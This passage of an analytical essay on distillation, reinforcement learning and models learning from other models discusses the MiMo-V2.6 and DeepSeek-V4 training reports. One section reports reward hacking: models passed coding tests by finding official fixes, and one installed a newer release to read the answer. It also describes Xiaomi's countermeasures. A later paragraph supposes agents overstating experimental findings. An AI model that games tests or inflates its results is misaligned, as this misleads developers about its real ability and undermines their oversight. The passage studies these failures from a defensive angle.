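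Xiaomi has since given distillation a smaller role. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a single large run of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks, which cost $2.6 million for the larger model, Pro, and $0.9 million for the smaller one, Flash. Distillation follows, mainly to add skills that are hard to reward, such as long game-development projects and scientific research. Training starts with pre-training, not with the distilled MiMo-V2-Flash.

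Scores on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, show how hard it is to credit improvement to any one step. MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 19.0. Its successor, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, scored 58.4 before the large reinforcement learning run, 72.6 after it, and 71.9 as the finished model, after distillation. The corresponding three scores for Flash were 48.7, 65.7 and 67.9. Distillation therefore seems to have changed little on this benchmark, although the final tests may have used slightly different settings. Most of the improvement between versions came before the reinforcement learning run, from some mixture of pre-training, a further training phase on agent tasks and a short stage on example answers. MiMo-V2.5 had also used several teachers, so that method can't explain the difference between versions.

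Developers write such reports to describe a product, and they have little reason to pay for a second full-size model that differs in only one step. Readers can therefore only compare two complete versions, and that comparison mixes the effects of new data, more computing power, better tests and distillation.

### Where the correction comes from

Almost every specialist in these reports gained its ability from rewards that check its work against something external, such as tests or known answers. For MiMo-V2-Flash, the checked work included about 120,000 coding tasks, 90,000 of them from real projects, and 150,000 search questions with verifiable answers. A wrong repair fails its tests no matter how many models would have voted for it. Such checks provide much more outside information than choosing the best round did in the experiments on pools.

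For tasks without a definite answer, the boundary between feedback from inside and outside the pool is less clear. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a model that judges its own answers. DeepSeek's researchers use reinforcement learning to train it both to write and to evaluate, and they say a small, varied set of human judgements is enough. This is the closest any part of these pipelines comes to a pool that judges itself. Written criteria for good answers still guide the judge, and the human judgements can correct it. Where neither applies, the generation–verification gap again limits what the model can learn from the judge.

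Developers also have to keep models from gaming the outside signals meant to correct them. During the work on *MiMo-V2.6*, models sometimes passed software tests by finding the official fix instead of working it out. One installed a newer release of the program it was meant to fix and read the answer there. Xiaomi's researchers removed such leaks from the test environments, cut off network access to published solutions and trained a grader to compare attempts. They also had another agent search repeatedly for other ways to cheat until it found none. Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts during the final run.

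This kind of reward measures whether the tests pass, which isn't quite the same as whether the repair is good. To narrow the gap, Xiaomi's researchers had an agent audit four attempts at each coding task. It looked for wrong repairs that passed and sound ones that failed, which are signs of a faulty test. A specialist that learned from faulty tests would spread its bad habits during distillation, as agents spread cheating in Vaid's experiments.

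### Teaching between companies

A student model can also learn from another company's model. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* that developers can train an open model on the behaviour of a closed one without access to the closed model's weights. A company that sells access to its model therefore also supplies rivals with text they could train on, even if its terms of use forbid it.

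Some developers openly train one company's model on the output of another's. Ma and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI released for download, to write example answers for instruction following, so their starting model had already learned from another developer's model before the specialists began to train. Xiaomi instead used its own larger model as the teacher, training a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family on its output and releasing the result as MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B.

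These transfers are also one-way, since OpenAI's model learned nothing from the student models that copied its answers. If the weaker company gains mainly from the stronger one's outputs, its progress is evidence that it is catching up, but not much evidence about whether the two could raise each other's ability. Mutual teaching would require each developer to train on the other's text over several generations, as in the theory of Vu and colleagues. This could happen unplanned as models' answers accumulate on public websites.

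Borrowed text also makes it harder to interpret a developer's own loop. Suppose a company's specialist models improve by five points, but some of their example answers came from a stronger rival's model. An outsider who doesn't know this would credit the loop with ability that the rival's model supplied. To tell where the improvement came from, the outsider would need a full list of the models that wrote, filtered or graded the training text. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, however, describes one of its graders only as an "advanced" language model.

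### How automated AI research differs from peer teaching

AI can help improve AI in ways other than peer teaching. For *MiMo-V2.6*, agents wrote programming tasks and their tests, built imitations of professional software for training and graded attempts. Agents could also run experiments, such as comparisons of training methods. Such help could speed up AI research even if pools gained nothing from their own answers. However, a list of the agents' tasks doesn't show how much faster the research became, which would require a comparison with similar work done without agents.

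Automated experiments differ from peer teaching because their results don't depend on what the models believe. Suppose three agents have to decide which of two training methods is better, and each has a 40% chance of being right, independently of the others. Their majority vote is right only 35% of the time. Now suppose they instead train a small model with each method and compare the results, and this test identifies the better method 80% of the time. The test is just as accurate when all three agents expected the other method to win.

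By the information argument, the test result is an outside signal that debate among the same agents cannot replace. Automated research is less like a vote than like the specialists' reinforcement learning, which runs programs and checks whether they pass tests.

Before distillation begins, a pool could still lose the correction that experiments provide. If the agents' write-ups overstated what their experiments found, and other models trained on the write-ups instead of the measurements, those models would learn the exaggerated claims.
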